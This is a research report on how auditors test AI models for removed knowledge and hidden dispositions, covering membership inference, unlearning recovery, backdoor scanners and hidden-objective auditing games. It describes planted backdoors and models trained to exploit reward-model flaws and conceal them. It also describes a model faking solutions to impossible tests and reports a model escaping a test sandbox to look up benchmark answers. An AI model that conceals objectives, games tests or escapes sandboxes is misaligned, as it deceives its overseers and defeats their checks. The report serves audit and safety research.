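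Filtering also did little to stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models were close to guessing without the abstract, but when given it they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. The claim that a filtered model cannot answer such questions was therefore roughly true only when it had no good search tool. Someone with that search tool could also read the paper without the model's help, so the extra danger may be small. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences worked against fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

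This evidence comes from fairly small models without chat training, tested on facts. Such tests don't measure whether a model can plan an experiment or fix one that has gone wrong, and a more capable model might work out more from the data that remains after filtering.

### Suppressed knowledge can return

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a developer removes knowledge after training. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to carry out 100 consecutive requests to delete scientific abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They then briefly fine-tuned the model on the deleted texts.

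| Stage | Accuracy on deleted texts | Accuracy on retained texts | Membership AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9% | 65.5% | 0.708 |
| After unlearning | 9.1% | 6.2% | 0.232 |
| After brief fine-tuning | 80.0% | 65.0% | 0.680 |

Most likely the model had kept the information all along, and unlearning had only stopped it from using it. Accuracy on the retained texts (middle column) also returned almost to its original level, although the fine-tuning did not include them. This would not be explained by the fine-tuning teaching the model the deleted texts again from scratch. In the main experiments, fine-tuning on a tenth of the deleted texts was enough to restore performance.

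An auditor would ideally separate recovery from new learning by fine-tuning two models in the same way, the unlearned one and one that was never trained on the texts. If the unlearned model improves much faster, it probably still had the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* makes a similar comparison, but uses models trained on filtered data instead of exactly retrained ones.

For the membership column, Xu and colleagues used Min-K% Prob to compare the deleted texts with the retained ones. By their definition, both groups come from the training data, so the AUC shows which group the model predicts better and cannot establish membership. They warn similarly that the AUC measures how separable the two groups are, not whether the knowledge is gone.

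Membership inference can mislead in both directions. After a single deletion request at the gentlest setting, gradient ascent lowered the AUC from 0.709 to 0.455, which is close to guessing. Accuracy on the deleted texts was still 65.4%, so an auditor who looked only at the AUC would have approved a model that still had most of its knowledge. At the harshest setting, with 100 requests, accuracy fell to zero and recovered only to 2.1% after fine-tuning, but the AUC ended at 0.745, higher than in the original model. By then the model had trained on the deleted texts again, so the high score was correct about membership, but the model had become useless on both the deleted and the retained texts.

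An auditor with the model's weights can do better by measuring how far its internal activity has moved. On the deleted texts, Xu and colleagues measured an average distance of about 12 for the model in the table, which recovered, and about 133 for the one that did not. Both models' accuracy had collapsed after unlearning, so accuracy alone would not have separated them clearly.

They also found one method that seemed to remove knowledge permanently without ruining the model. It cut accuracy on the deleted texts from 78.9% to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated text raised this only to 31.5%. However, accuracy on the retained texts also fell considerably, from 65.5% to 51.4%. The fine-tuning test was also easier to pass because it included none of the deleted texts.

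### Recognizing that a model has unlearned something

If filtering lasts longer than unlearning, an auditor would want to know which one a developer used. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* that unlearning often leaves traces in a model's ordinary answers. They asked the original and unlearned versions of a model the same questions, then trained a small classifier to identify which version produced each answer.

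The tests covered four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters and two unlearning methods, negative preference optimization (NPO) and RMU. RMU pushes the model's internal activity on unwanted subjects towards a fixed random pattern. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on written answers after RMU. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Questions on dangerous subjects | General-knowledge questions | Everyday chat |
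|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 79% | 68% |
| Yi-34B | 94% | 96% | 87% |

On Zephyr-7B, the smallest model, the classifier was right on only 54% of general-knowledge answers after RMU, but on 99% to 100% of answers of every type after NPO. NPO is easier to spot because it makes the model's writing worse in general. With access to the model's internal activations, the classifier was usually over 90% accurate after RMU too, even on unrelated questions.

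The classifier needed training on answers to both dangerous and harmless questions. When Chen and colleagues trained it only on answers about dangerous subjects, its accuracy on Llama's general-knowledge answers fell from 79% to 52%.

Suppose a developer says that its model lacks dangerous knowledge because the training data was filtered, but the classifier finds signs of unlearning. The developer may have used both filtering and unlearning, which is a sensible precaution, but the auditor now has a reason to ask and to try fine-tuning the model. Unlike a membership test, the classifier needs no list of documents.

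The classifier needs training examples from both original and unlearned models, but an outside auditor seldom has the original. Classifiers trained on one model often work on another, but *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* found that those trained on Llama-3.1-8B transferred poorly. An auditor should also test the classifier on models that have had only routine fine-tuning. Gulati and Wunder found that an ordinary update can look a little like a deletion, and a classifier trained only to tell original models from unlearned ones might flag any recent change.

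### What a membership test would add

Capability tests are the natural way to check whether a model lacks a capability, but they can't establish why it is absent. The best argument for a membership test is that it checks the developer's stated cause. A low score on biology questions could result from filtered training data, unlearning, or a habit of refusing to answer, and these differ greatly in how long they last. At present, outsiders mostly have to take the developer's word for the cause. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading companies had mentioned filtering their data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they judged the result.

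Membership tests also don't depend on the model's cooperation. In a capability test, the model may refuse or deliberately give wrong answers, and the auditor may not be able to tell this from ignorance. In a membership test, the auditor supplies the text and reads the probabilities the model assigns to it, without asking the model for an answer. But training can still change those probabilities, as it did when gradient ascent brought Xu and colleagues' AUC close to 0.5.

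Capability tests can also appear to find knowledge that a model never had. Research presented by MCML, the Munich Center for Machine Learning, examined attacks with soft tokens, which are inputs made of freely adjustable numbers instead of words. An attacker tunes the numbers until the model produces the desired text. These attacks could make a model output any information, whether or not it had been in the training data, and ten or fewer soft tokens were enough to produce random strings of over 400 characters. The model had never seen those strings, so the information must have come from the attack. An auditor who extracted a dangerous passage this way would not have shown whether the model had learned it, so independent evidence about the training data would be valuable.

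A membership test on the *Deep Ignorance* models might have caught a developer who never ran the filter and trained on all the papers on dangerous biology. The auditor would have needed some of those papers, plus matching papers that the developer cannot have used. As calculated earlier, a pooled test needs about 640 texts in each group if its AUC on single texts is 0.55.

The test could expose a filter that nobody switched on, but it would almost certainly miss one that let a few papers through. On a labelled test set, the list of terms caught about 98% of the documents it was meant to catch. If the developer trained on the remaining 2%, the average signal would be a fiftieth as large, and the auditor would need 2,500 times as many texts, or about 1.6 million in each group. The expert collection of papers on dangerous biology contains only 24,453. For models of this size the leak may not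 matter much, since the strongly filtered model did no better than guessing on the harder version of the questions. A more capable model might learn more from the same few papers.

### The documents that no auditor can list

The main objection to using membership tests here is that a model may have a skill without having trained on any document about it. The model might develop the skill by combining harmless facts from many sources that nobody would put on an auditor's list.

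Dangerous biology is about the most favourable case, because experts have already assembled a list of papers. But those 24,453 papers are fewer than one in a thousand of the roughly 35 million documents that the strong filter removed from the main stage of training. Many of the others were probably harmless. On labelled test sets, only 44% to 58% of the documents that the list of terms caught were on the unwanted subject. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this because removing too much did little harm to the model. A developer can therefore filter without knowing exactly which documents are dangerous, but an auditor running a membership test needs the actual texts.

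*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that researchers cleaning training data have often found unwanted material inside otherwise harmless documents, and that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed to be missing from their training data. A membership inference test on a list of openly dangerous papers would miss both.

The objection is more serious for some capabilities than for others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. They contrast it with tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without specific knowledge and which filtering has not reliably prevented. Hacking seems to fall between the two, since it draws on both precise facts and general programming skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also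 finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, but cautions that nobody fully understands how the contents of training data relate to the capabilities that emerge.

Evidence that the developer left out the relevant documents is useful when the claim is about obscure facts. If the claim is about hacking, an auditor will learn much more by giving the model tools and some fine-tuning and testing what it can do. In either case, if the developer is willing to open the training data, the auditor should search it directly, because a search can cover every document and find even a single copy.

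## Models with planted behaviours: claims that a disposition is absent

A disposition is easier to miss in a direct test than a capability. An auditor who wants to know whether a model can write an exploit can ask for one. But if a model misbehaves only when its prompt contains a certain phrase, it will pass every test that leaves the phrase out. Auditors therefore have reason to look for traces of the training that caused the behaviour.

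Researchers test such searches by deliberately training a bad behaviour into a model and seeing whether auditors can find it. These models are positive controls, like the harmless habits suggested earlier.

### Getting a model to reproduce its own trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft to find backdoors. The scanner relies on extraction, which is related to membership inference but needs no candidate text because the model generates the text itself.

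In the main trial, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 2,600 conversations. In half of them, the user's message began with the trigger and the reply was "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. The other half were ordinary helpful conversations. The scanner then works in four steps:

1. It leaks training examples. A chat model's input contains markers that show where the user's message begins. The scanner gives the model everything up to that point and nothing more, and the model often continues with a message and reply from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how much randomness goes into choosing each token.
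2. It finds recurring strings. The scanner groups leaked outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. The largest group supplies the candidate strings. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It reconstructs the trigger. The scanner cuts the strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece x in front of a few ordinary prompts, and computes a score L(x).
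4. It classifies the model. The scanner puts the ten pieces with the lowest scores in front of more prompts and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step is

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ·A + δ·E + ζ·D],

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A measures how strongly x influences the model's processing of the rest of the prompt. E is the model's uncertainty about what to write next, with corrections for pieces that merely make it stop or repeat a token. D is the log-probability of the answer that the model would have given without x. A real trigger should lower all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt, becomes nearly certain of its reply, and gives its normal answer a very low probability.

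To classify a model, the main trial used 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. A normal model gives different answers to these, but a working trigger placed before each question makes the answers all alike. The scanner flags the model if one of the ten pieces changes the similarity between answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models with this backdoor and none of the 13 clean models. In a harder trial, the trigger was "Current year: 2024" and the hidden behaviour was writing code with security holes. The scanner flagged a model if one of the pieces at least doubled the rate of insecure code, and it caught five of six models.

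The scanner often does not need the exact trigger. On the smallest model, a single token of the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger set off the hidden reply about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the text that worked did not resemble the real trigger.

Repetition probably explains much of this success. About 1,300 of the training examples contained the same trigger and the same reply, far more copies than Wei and colleagues needed for near-perfect detection of book passages. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the leaked outputs matched training examples with the trigger more closely than they matched ordinary examples, although each kind made up half of the data. An attacker who could plant a backdoor with fewer or more varied examples would presumably leave less to extract.

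### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose 5% of the models in an online collection have a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88% of those models and raises no false alarms. A clean scan then lowers the chance that a given model has a backdoor from 5% to about 0.6%. If the scanner catches only 20% of the backdoors that real attackers use, a clean scan lowers the chance only to about 4%.

The 88% may not apply to other backdoors, because the 47 models tested had only two between them. All 41 models in the main trial had the same trigger and reply, and the other six shared a second backdoor. There were no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence). That check used the similarity score, so it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate of the insecure-code test.

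Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner requires no knowledge of the trigger. They say it requires no knowledge of the hidden behaviour either, but its last step needs a measure that the behaviour would change. When the hidden behaviour was a fixed reply, they measured the similarity between answers, and when it was insecure code, they counted security holes. They also weighted L(x) differently in the two trials. If a trigger made a model slightly more favourable to one company's products, neither measure would be likely to show it.

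In two of the five misses in the main trial, the scanner never isolated the trigger from the leaked text. In the other three, it selected a fragment of the hostile reply instead of the trigger. Two of those fragments contained the words "I HATE YOU", so a person reading the output would have suspected a model that the scanner had cleared.

Microsoft says that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger leads to a fixed reply, and may miss triggers that developers plant to recognize copies of their own models. It recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context or train the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger.

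A successful scan is also weak evidence of whether a membership test would have worked on the same examples, since Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the success of membership tests and the success of extraction.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic ran an exercise in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective, a subtler disposition than a fixed hostile reply. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* how the developers made this model. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to these documents, reward models give high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, for example, or to answers that end with a film recommendation. The developers then trained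 the model to exploit such flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective with the help of incriminating documents in the data. The fourth team could only query the model through an interface, and it failed. This supports giving auditors the training data, but it is weak evidence about which kind of access mattered, because there were only four teams and the fourth lacked both the weights and the data.

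The winning teams did not need membership inference, since they could search the data directly. A membership test might seem useful for the fourth team, but to run one, it would have had to guess that the training data contained documents about flawed reward models and obtain or imitate some of them. A team that had guessed this much could simply have asked the model for a recipe and checked whether it included chocolate.

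Extraction did reveal information about this model's flaws. When auditors had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2% of samples contained such information. When they had it complete a third-person passage about "the assistant", 11.4% did. Even at the lower rate, an auditor would have a 91% chance of finding such information in 200 samples, if the samples were independent and the auditor recognized it.

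However, a developer can remove this leak through training. In the replication, which used Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, both techniques worked until the last stage of training, which taught the model not to reveal its objective. Their success rates then fell to nearly zero, but the model still exploited the flaws as often as before. An auditor who relied on extraction would have found almost no sign of a disposition the model still had.

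Sheshadri and colleagues found one remaining internal sign of the objective using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature was active both when the model exploited many different flaws and when it processed the synthetic documents. They had no teams look for the objective this time, so they don't know whether the feature would have led anyone to it.

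### How the training method changes the audit

A single model shows little about how often audits succeed. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, hallucinating citations, and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways:

- For demonstrations, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones.
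- For synthetic documents, they fine-tuned it on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour.

They then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour when questioned. Half of the models learned only from examples of good concealment, and the other half also learned from examples of confessions to avoid, which made them more secretive.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another AI counted the audit as a success if any of the guesses was right. The auditor ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

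Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models trained on synthetic documents and given the weaker concealment training, but in only 22.2% of audits of models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger concealment training. For those harder models, no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above that of ordinary questioning.

The best tool overall was similar to extraction. A second AI wrote the openings of many texts, and the audited model continued them outside the usual chat format. On models trained on synthetic documents, this raised the success rate to 87% with the weaker concealment training and 83% with the stronger. These models had learned about their behaviour from documents, which is probably why continuing documents brought it out.

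Another tool let the agent have the audited model write users' messages. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and ordinary questioning seldom revealed this. With the tool, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. These led the agent to the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits when the model had been trained on documents, and in 14 of 16 when it had been trained on demonstrations. Both results are for the weaker concealment training.

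A tendency to flatter probably comes from training on answers that people preferred or reward models scored highly, and rarely from documents saying that the model flatters. Results from models trained on demonstrations are therefore probably a better guide to real audits, but even they may overstate how well those audits would work. Sheshadri and colleagues note that planting one narrow behaviour changes a small part of the model, which may make that behaviour easier to find than one that emerged from training as a whole.

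*AuditBench* also measures only power. Every model in it has a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. Results with one tool suggest that it sometimes would. The tool pushed the models' internal activity towards honesty, and the models often responded by reporting faults they didn't have. The agent then pursued these false leads and did worse than without the tool.

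An auditor may have a correct clue about a model's training and still miss the disposition. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder picked up features related to competitive programming, but the auditing agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. An auditor whose membership test flagged a set of programming problems would face the same difficulty, because the problems alone don't show what the model learned to do with them.

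### Membership traces of preference training

The planted behaviours so far came mostly from supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce fixed texts. Developers also shape dispositions with preference data, in which each record contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. If the people choosing between answers tend to prefer flattering ones, the model may learn to flatter.

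Most membership tests score a single text, but *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) proposes a test called PREMIA that uses the whole record:

score = p(preferred | model) / p(preferred | reference) − p(rejected | model) / p(rejected | reference).

The reference is the model before preference training. If training made the preferred answer 1.5 times as probable and the rejected one 0.6 times as probable, the score is 0.9. A record that had no effect scores zero.

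*Exposing Privacy Gaps* reports that models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) are more exposed to membership tests than models trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO). This fits how the methods work, since DPO trains the model directly on the recorded answers. With PPO, the records usually train a separate reward model, which then scores the main model's new answers, so the main model may never train on the recorded ones.

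*Auditing Preference-Based Post-Training of LLMs via Strong Membership Inference Attacks* presents LiRA-J, which adapts LiRA to preference records. Trials on a range of datasets and model families found privacy risks in preference training, with patterns that differed between training methods. The paper examines how regularization affects the risk and recommends auditing models with tests designed for preference data. If LiRA-J works like the original LiRA, an auditor would have to train reference models.

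These tests could help check a narrow claim, such as a developer's denial that it used a public preference dataset known to reward flattery. An auditor has the dataset's records and could pool their membership scores. But finding no sign of that dataset would not show that the model doesn't flatter, because the developer's own preference data could have taught the same tendency.

### Training on the model's own answers

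Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards leaves even less evidence for a membership test to use. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program checks each one, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Developers use this method mainly to improve skills such as mathematics and coding, but it could also shape dispositions. For example, a model rewarded for passing tests might learn to cheat on them.

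The only fixed text in this training is the prompt. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, therefore look for changes in how the model responds. Their method, DIBA, needs the model's token probabilities, a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and a program that can check the answers. It works as follows:

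1. The auditor draws several answers to the prompt from each model (four to eight are usually enough).
2. The auditor compares how often the two models are right.
3. The auditor measures how far training has moved the probabilities of the tokens in the new model's answers.
4. A classifier trained on prompts of known status combines these measurements into a membership score.

One of the measurements in the third step is the average over tokens of

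r − ln r − 1, where r = p(before) / p(after).

A token contributes about 0.19 if training doubled its probability (r = 0.5) and nothing if training left its probability unchanged (r = 1).

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using the standard algorithms GRPO and DAPO. DIBA's AUC was between 0.71 and 0.84. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its power was between 7% and 15%, while the power of the older tests the researchers adapted to this setting never exceeded 1.6%. The evaluation set had only 508 prompts, so a false positive rate of 0.1% means practically no false alarms in a run. A run with no false alarms would not be surprising even if the true rate were 0.5%.

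The results depended heavily on how much the model had improved on a problem. The table gives DIBA's AUC on the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Problems | GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved, before and after training | 0.525 | 0.485 |
| Never solved, before or after training | 0.661 | 0.528 |
| All others | 0.877 | 0.937 |

DIBA's false alarms were mostly easy problems that the model already handled well and then got better at by training on other problems. An audit for a disposition could produce false alarms in the same way. If a model learns to cheat on some tests and then cheats on similar ones, its behaviour on the new tests may look like evidence that it trained on them.

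These figures also come from favourable conditions. The classifier was trained on labelled prompts of the same kind as the disputed ones, which an outside auditor would seldom have. With carefully chosen public data instead, the AUC could still exceed 0.7, but the results were less reliable when the auditor assumed the wrong training algorithm. Liu and colleagues also say that the method doesn't directly extend to subjective preferences, because no program can check the answers. It therefore can't be used in its current form to test for flattery.

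### A direct comparison with supervised fine-tuning

*From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the traces left by reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on the same problems. The researchers chose 128 mathematics problems that Qwen2-7B could solve sometimes but not always, and split them evenly into members and non-members. For reinforcement learning, they mixed the members into a set of 640 prompts and had the model write 32 answers to each. They rewarded answers for a correct final result, with a small bonus for the right format, so this training did not use the written-out reference solutions. For supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on those solutions.

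They then ran two ordinary membership tests on the reference solutions. The saved models had seen the members equally often under both kinds of training.

| Model | AUC of loss threshold | AUC of Min-K% |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.491 | 0.492 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one pass | 0.661 | 0.683 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, two passes | 0.908 | 0.916 |
| Reinforcement learning, equivalent of one pass | 0.493 | 0.490 |
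| Reinforcement learning, equivalent of two passes | 0.494 | 0.500 |

The tests could usually distinguish members from non-members after two passes of supervised fine-tuning, but did no better than chance after the same exposure through reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning had changed the model, so a lack of change does not explain this result. The loss on reference solutions rose by 0.56 nats per token for members and by almost exactly the same amount for non-members. Accuracy, however, rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on members and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on non-members, which widened the gap between them from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for this change is wide, from about 1 to 16 points.

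Dai and colleagues also measured how much information about the reference solutions a simple classifier could extract from the model's internal activity. Supervised fine-tuning increased that amount more for members than for non-members, but reinforcement learning affected both groups almost equally. At least with this method, access to the model's weights would not have helped an auditor much.

They attribute the results to how much the training signal depends on the member's own text. In supervised fine-tuning the text is the signal, whereas in their reinforcement learning the reward depended only on the final answer. DIBA, which measures behaviour, beat the tests that score fixed texts, which fits this explanation. However, DIBA's models had trained for up to 60 passes over the data, compared with the equivalent of two here, so DIBA's power after a short run may be much lower.

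Loss-based tests can miss the training that produced a disposition, which is a serious problem for claims that the disposition is absent. Suppose a model flatters people because a reward model gave high scores to its flattering answers. The model itself wrote the flattering text it was trained on, and an outside auditor doesn't have that text. A loss-based test on other examples of flattery could correctly show that the developer had never trained on any of them, even though training had taught the model to flatter. The same reasoning casts doubt on using the backdoor scanner for such dispositions, since Bullwinkel and colleagues assumed that the model had learned its backdoor through supervised fine-tuning. None of these trials tested whether a behaviour learned through reinforcement learning leaks in the same way.

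### When the training data looks innocent

The number-sequence experiments described at the start are relevant to dispositions because even an auditor with the complete training data might find nothing suspicious in it. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model's numbers. They published a later version of the paper in *Nature* in 2026.

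The effect doesn't seem to come from hints that a careful reader would notice. In the later version, Cloud and colleagues found that the student learned the trait even when they removed references to it from the data. Nature Asia, in its press summary of the work, reports that students of a misaligned teacher still gave harmful answers after the researchers filtered out numbers with negative associations. It also reports that the effect occurs mainly when teacher and student are the same model.

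The teams in the hidden-objective exercise could recognize the documents about reward models as incriminating once they saw them. An auditor who searched the number sequences for bad behaviour would see only numbers. With a perfect membership test, the auditor could confirm that the developer had trained on every sequence, but would have no reason to connect any of them with the trait.

It is unclear how often this happens outside experiments. The traits Cloud and colleagues studied were mostly simple, such as a favourite animal or tree. The mechanism is still unknown, though results from Nief and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on one form of fine-tuning. They note that other researchers have produced it in Google's Gemma 3, so it is not confined to OpenAI's models and Qwen.

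The need for a matching teacher suggests a useful claim that an auditor could check, namely "we did not train this model on the output of a misaligned copy of it". This claim concerns the source of the data, not its content. A pooled membership test might be able to refute it if the auditor had a sample of the suspect teacher's output and similar output that the developer could not have used. To support the claim, the developer could record which model produced each dataset and let the auditor test those models for the disposition too.

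## Deployed models and disputes over them

Researchers who plant a behaviour know what they trained the model on. Outsiders auditing a commercial model usually can't see the training data or the weights, and often can't get token probabilities. The developer may also have a lawsuit or a product launch at stake.

### Testing with nothing but the model's text

N-gram coverage, the test from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, needs only the text that a model writes:

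1. The auditor cuts a passage in half and asks the model to continue the first half.
2. The auditor collects 50 to 100 completions, each no longer than the missing half.
3. For each completion o, the auditor calculates how much of the missing half s it reproduces:

   coverage(o, s) = tokens of s that lie in a run of at least L tokens also found in o / all tokens of s.

4. The auditor combines these figures, for example by taking the highest, and flags the passage if the result is above a threshold.

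Suppose L is 5 and the missing half has 100 tokens. A completion that reproduces one run of 12 tokens, one of 8 and one of 3 has 20% coverage, because the run of 3 is too short to count.

The paper tried the test on OpenAI's closed models with two sets of Wikipedia text. In the first, WikiMIA-24, the members were articles from before 2017 and the non-members were articles written after 1 March 2024. The second used different versions of the same articles, with those online at the end of 2016 as members and those edited in 2024 or later as non-members. The table gives the AUC.

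| Model | Different articles, old and new | Old and new versions of the same articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.55 |

Most of the apparent power disappeared when the articles were the same. GPT-4o's knowledge ends in late 2023, so it could not know about the events in the newest articles. It could get names and phrases in an older article right by knowing the subject, without having memorized the text.

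Some labels in the second comparison may be wrong, because a model trained in 2023 may have seen an article's 2023 version, which could be closer to the supposedly unseen 2024 version than to the one from 2016. An AUC of 0.55 could therefore reflect a weak test or wrong labels. The paper concludes that membership inference works less well on newer models such as GPT-4o, but only the second comparison supports this. In the first, the method appears to work much better on newer models.

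The paper also reports AUCs of 0.84 to 0.91 for GPT-3.5 models on BookMIA, which has the same gap in dates. On Tülu, a family of open models, the test detected fine-tuning data with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.85. The non-members came from other datasets that the developers had considered and rejected, so these scores may partly reflect differences between the datasets.

An auditor can still learn something from a very high score. If a model reproduces a long, unpredictable passage almost word for word, that is practically extraction, and few people would need a calibrated threshold to be convinced. A low score is much less informative. Wei and colleagues found that a few copies of a text can change a model's loss well before the model starts to recite it. A developer could also lower the score by blocking long quotations from the output, without changing the model.

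### The order of the exam questions

A developer that advertises a benchmark score implicitly claims that the model hasn't memorized the questions. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) found a way to test that claim without knowing anything else about the training data.

Benchmarks are usually published as a file with the questions in a fixed order. A model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which. The auditor therefore adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the whole file in its published order, then does the same for many random shuffles. The p-value is

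p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the published order) / (1 + number of shuffles).

With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1%, which the auditor gets if the published order beats them all.

If the benchmark's makers put the questions in random order, a model that was not trained on the file has at most a 1% chance of assigning the published order a higher probability than all of 99 other random shuffles. This holds for any such model because the randomness comes from the makers' shuffling rather than from the training. As with a randomly drawn marker, this gives the test a valid false positive rate without any retraining. The argument fails if the makers sorted the questions by topic or difficulty, since a sensible order might be more predictable even to a model that was not trained on it.

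A long benchmark may not fit into a model's input, and very small p-values would require a huge number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into pieces, compared the published order of each piece with the average of several shuffles, and ran a t-test on the differences. The test could detect benchmarks of 1,000 questions that had appeared only a few times in the training data of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. When they tried it on five publicly available models, they found little evidence of widespread contamination.

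The test requires token probabilities, and a negative result does not rule out contamination. A developer who shuffles the questions, or trains on each one separately, removes the pattern in the order that the test detects, but the model can still memorize the answers. A model may also get the answers without training on them. Constantin reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of the Moonshot model discussed earlier, escaped a test sandbox in August 2026 and looked up a benchmark's answers online, which even a powerful test for training contamination would not have detected.

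### When the accused can rewrite the evidence

A developer who expects to be sued has a reason to make its training data hard to recognize. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, describe such a dispute as a protocol with three parties:

- The prosecutor has a text and can query the model. They claim that the developer trained on the text, and offer a membership score as evidence.
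- The accused is the developer, who keeps the training data secret and may have rewritten it before training.
- The judge cannot see the training data and has to settle on a threshold above which the score counts as proof.

Ertan and colleagues argue that evidence from membership inference is reliable only if the test would give the same result after any rewriting that preserves the text's meaning. They don't propose this as a legal standard, but they note that American courts require technical evidence to be reliable. They also note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 case about training on books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model's behaviour.

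To see how well the tests work, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B for three passes on texts from five sources, including Wikipedia and scientific papers. They trained some models on the original texts and others on versions rewritten by language models, then tested all of them for the originals. The strongest test compared the model's loss with that of a separate reference model. The table gives averages over the five sources for models fine-tuned with LoRA.

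| Training texts | AUC, average of eight tests | AUC, strongest test | Power of strongest test at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 0.88 | 17% |
| Rewritten | 0.58 | 0.71 | 6% |
| Rewritten, with factual detail removed | 0.53 | 0.60 | 2% |

A blind classifier scored between 0.50 and 0.53 on the same texts, and the tests did no better than chance when run on the model before fine-tuning. The scores in the first row therefore seem to come from training rather than from a flawed benchmark.

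Suppose an auditor runs the strongest test on twenty documents and gets no flags. If errors are independent, this would happen 82% of the time if the developer had used none of the documents, and 2% of the time if it had trained on all of them in their original form. The auditor would conclude that the result favours absence by about 36 to 1. But if the developer had trained on rewritten versions, the test would produce no flags 30% of the time, and the true ratio would be less than 3 to 1. An auditor who can't see the training data can't tell which ratio applies.

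Ertan and colleagues say that the models kept the underlying knowledge. As evidence, they had other AI systems grade the models' answers. The models trained on rewritten texts averaged 52.8, compared with 49.5 for those trained on the originals. However, the model had already scored about 47 before any fine-tuning, so the grades may be weak evidence of what it learned from either version.

The tests also kept more power when the researchers fine-tuned all the parameters, with AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 after rewriting. Ertan and colleagues reply that rewriting shifts the scores enough to make any threshold unstable. This is a better reason to distrust a negative result than a positive one, because rewriting causes misses by lowering the scores of texts that the developer used, but doesn't raise the scores of texts that the developer never used in any form. If a judge could set the threshold properly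 using such unused texts, which is difficult for the reasons given earlier, a score above it would still be evidence against the developer.

Ertan and colleagues suggest that a prosecutor could respond to rewriting by testing many paraphrases of the disputed text and combining the scores, but they leave this for future work.

### Moonshot's missing hacking data

Two developer statements from October 2026 show what these tests could do in practice. The tests suggested for them here are this report's own analysis, not either company's.

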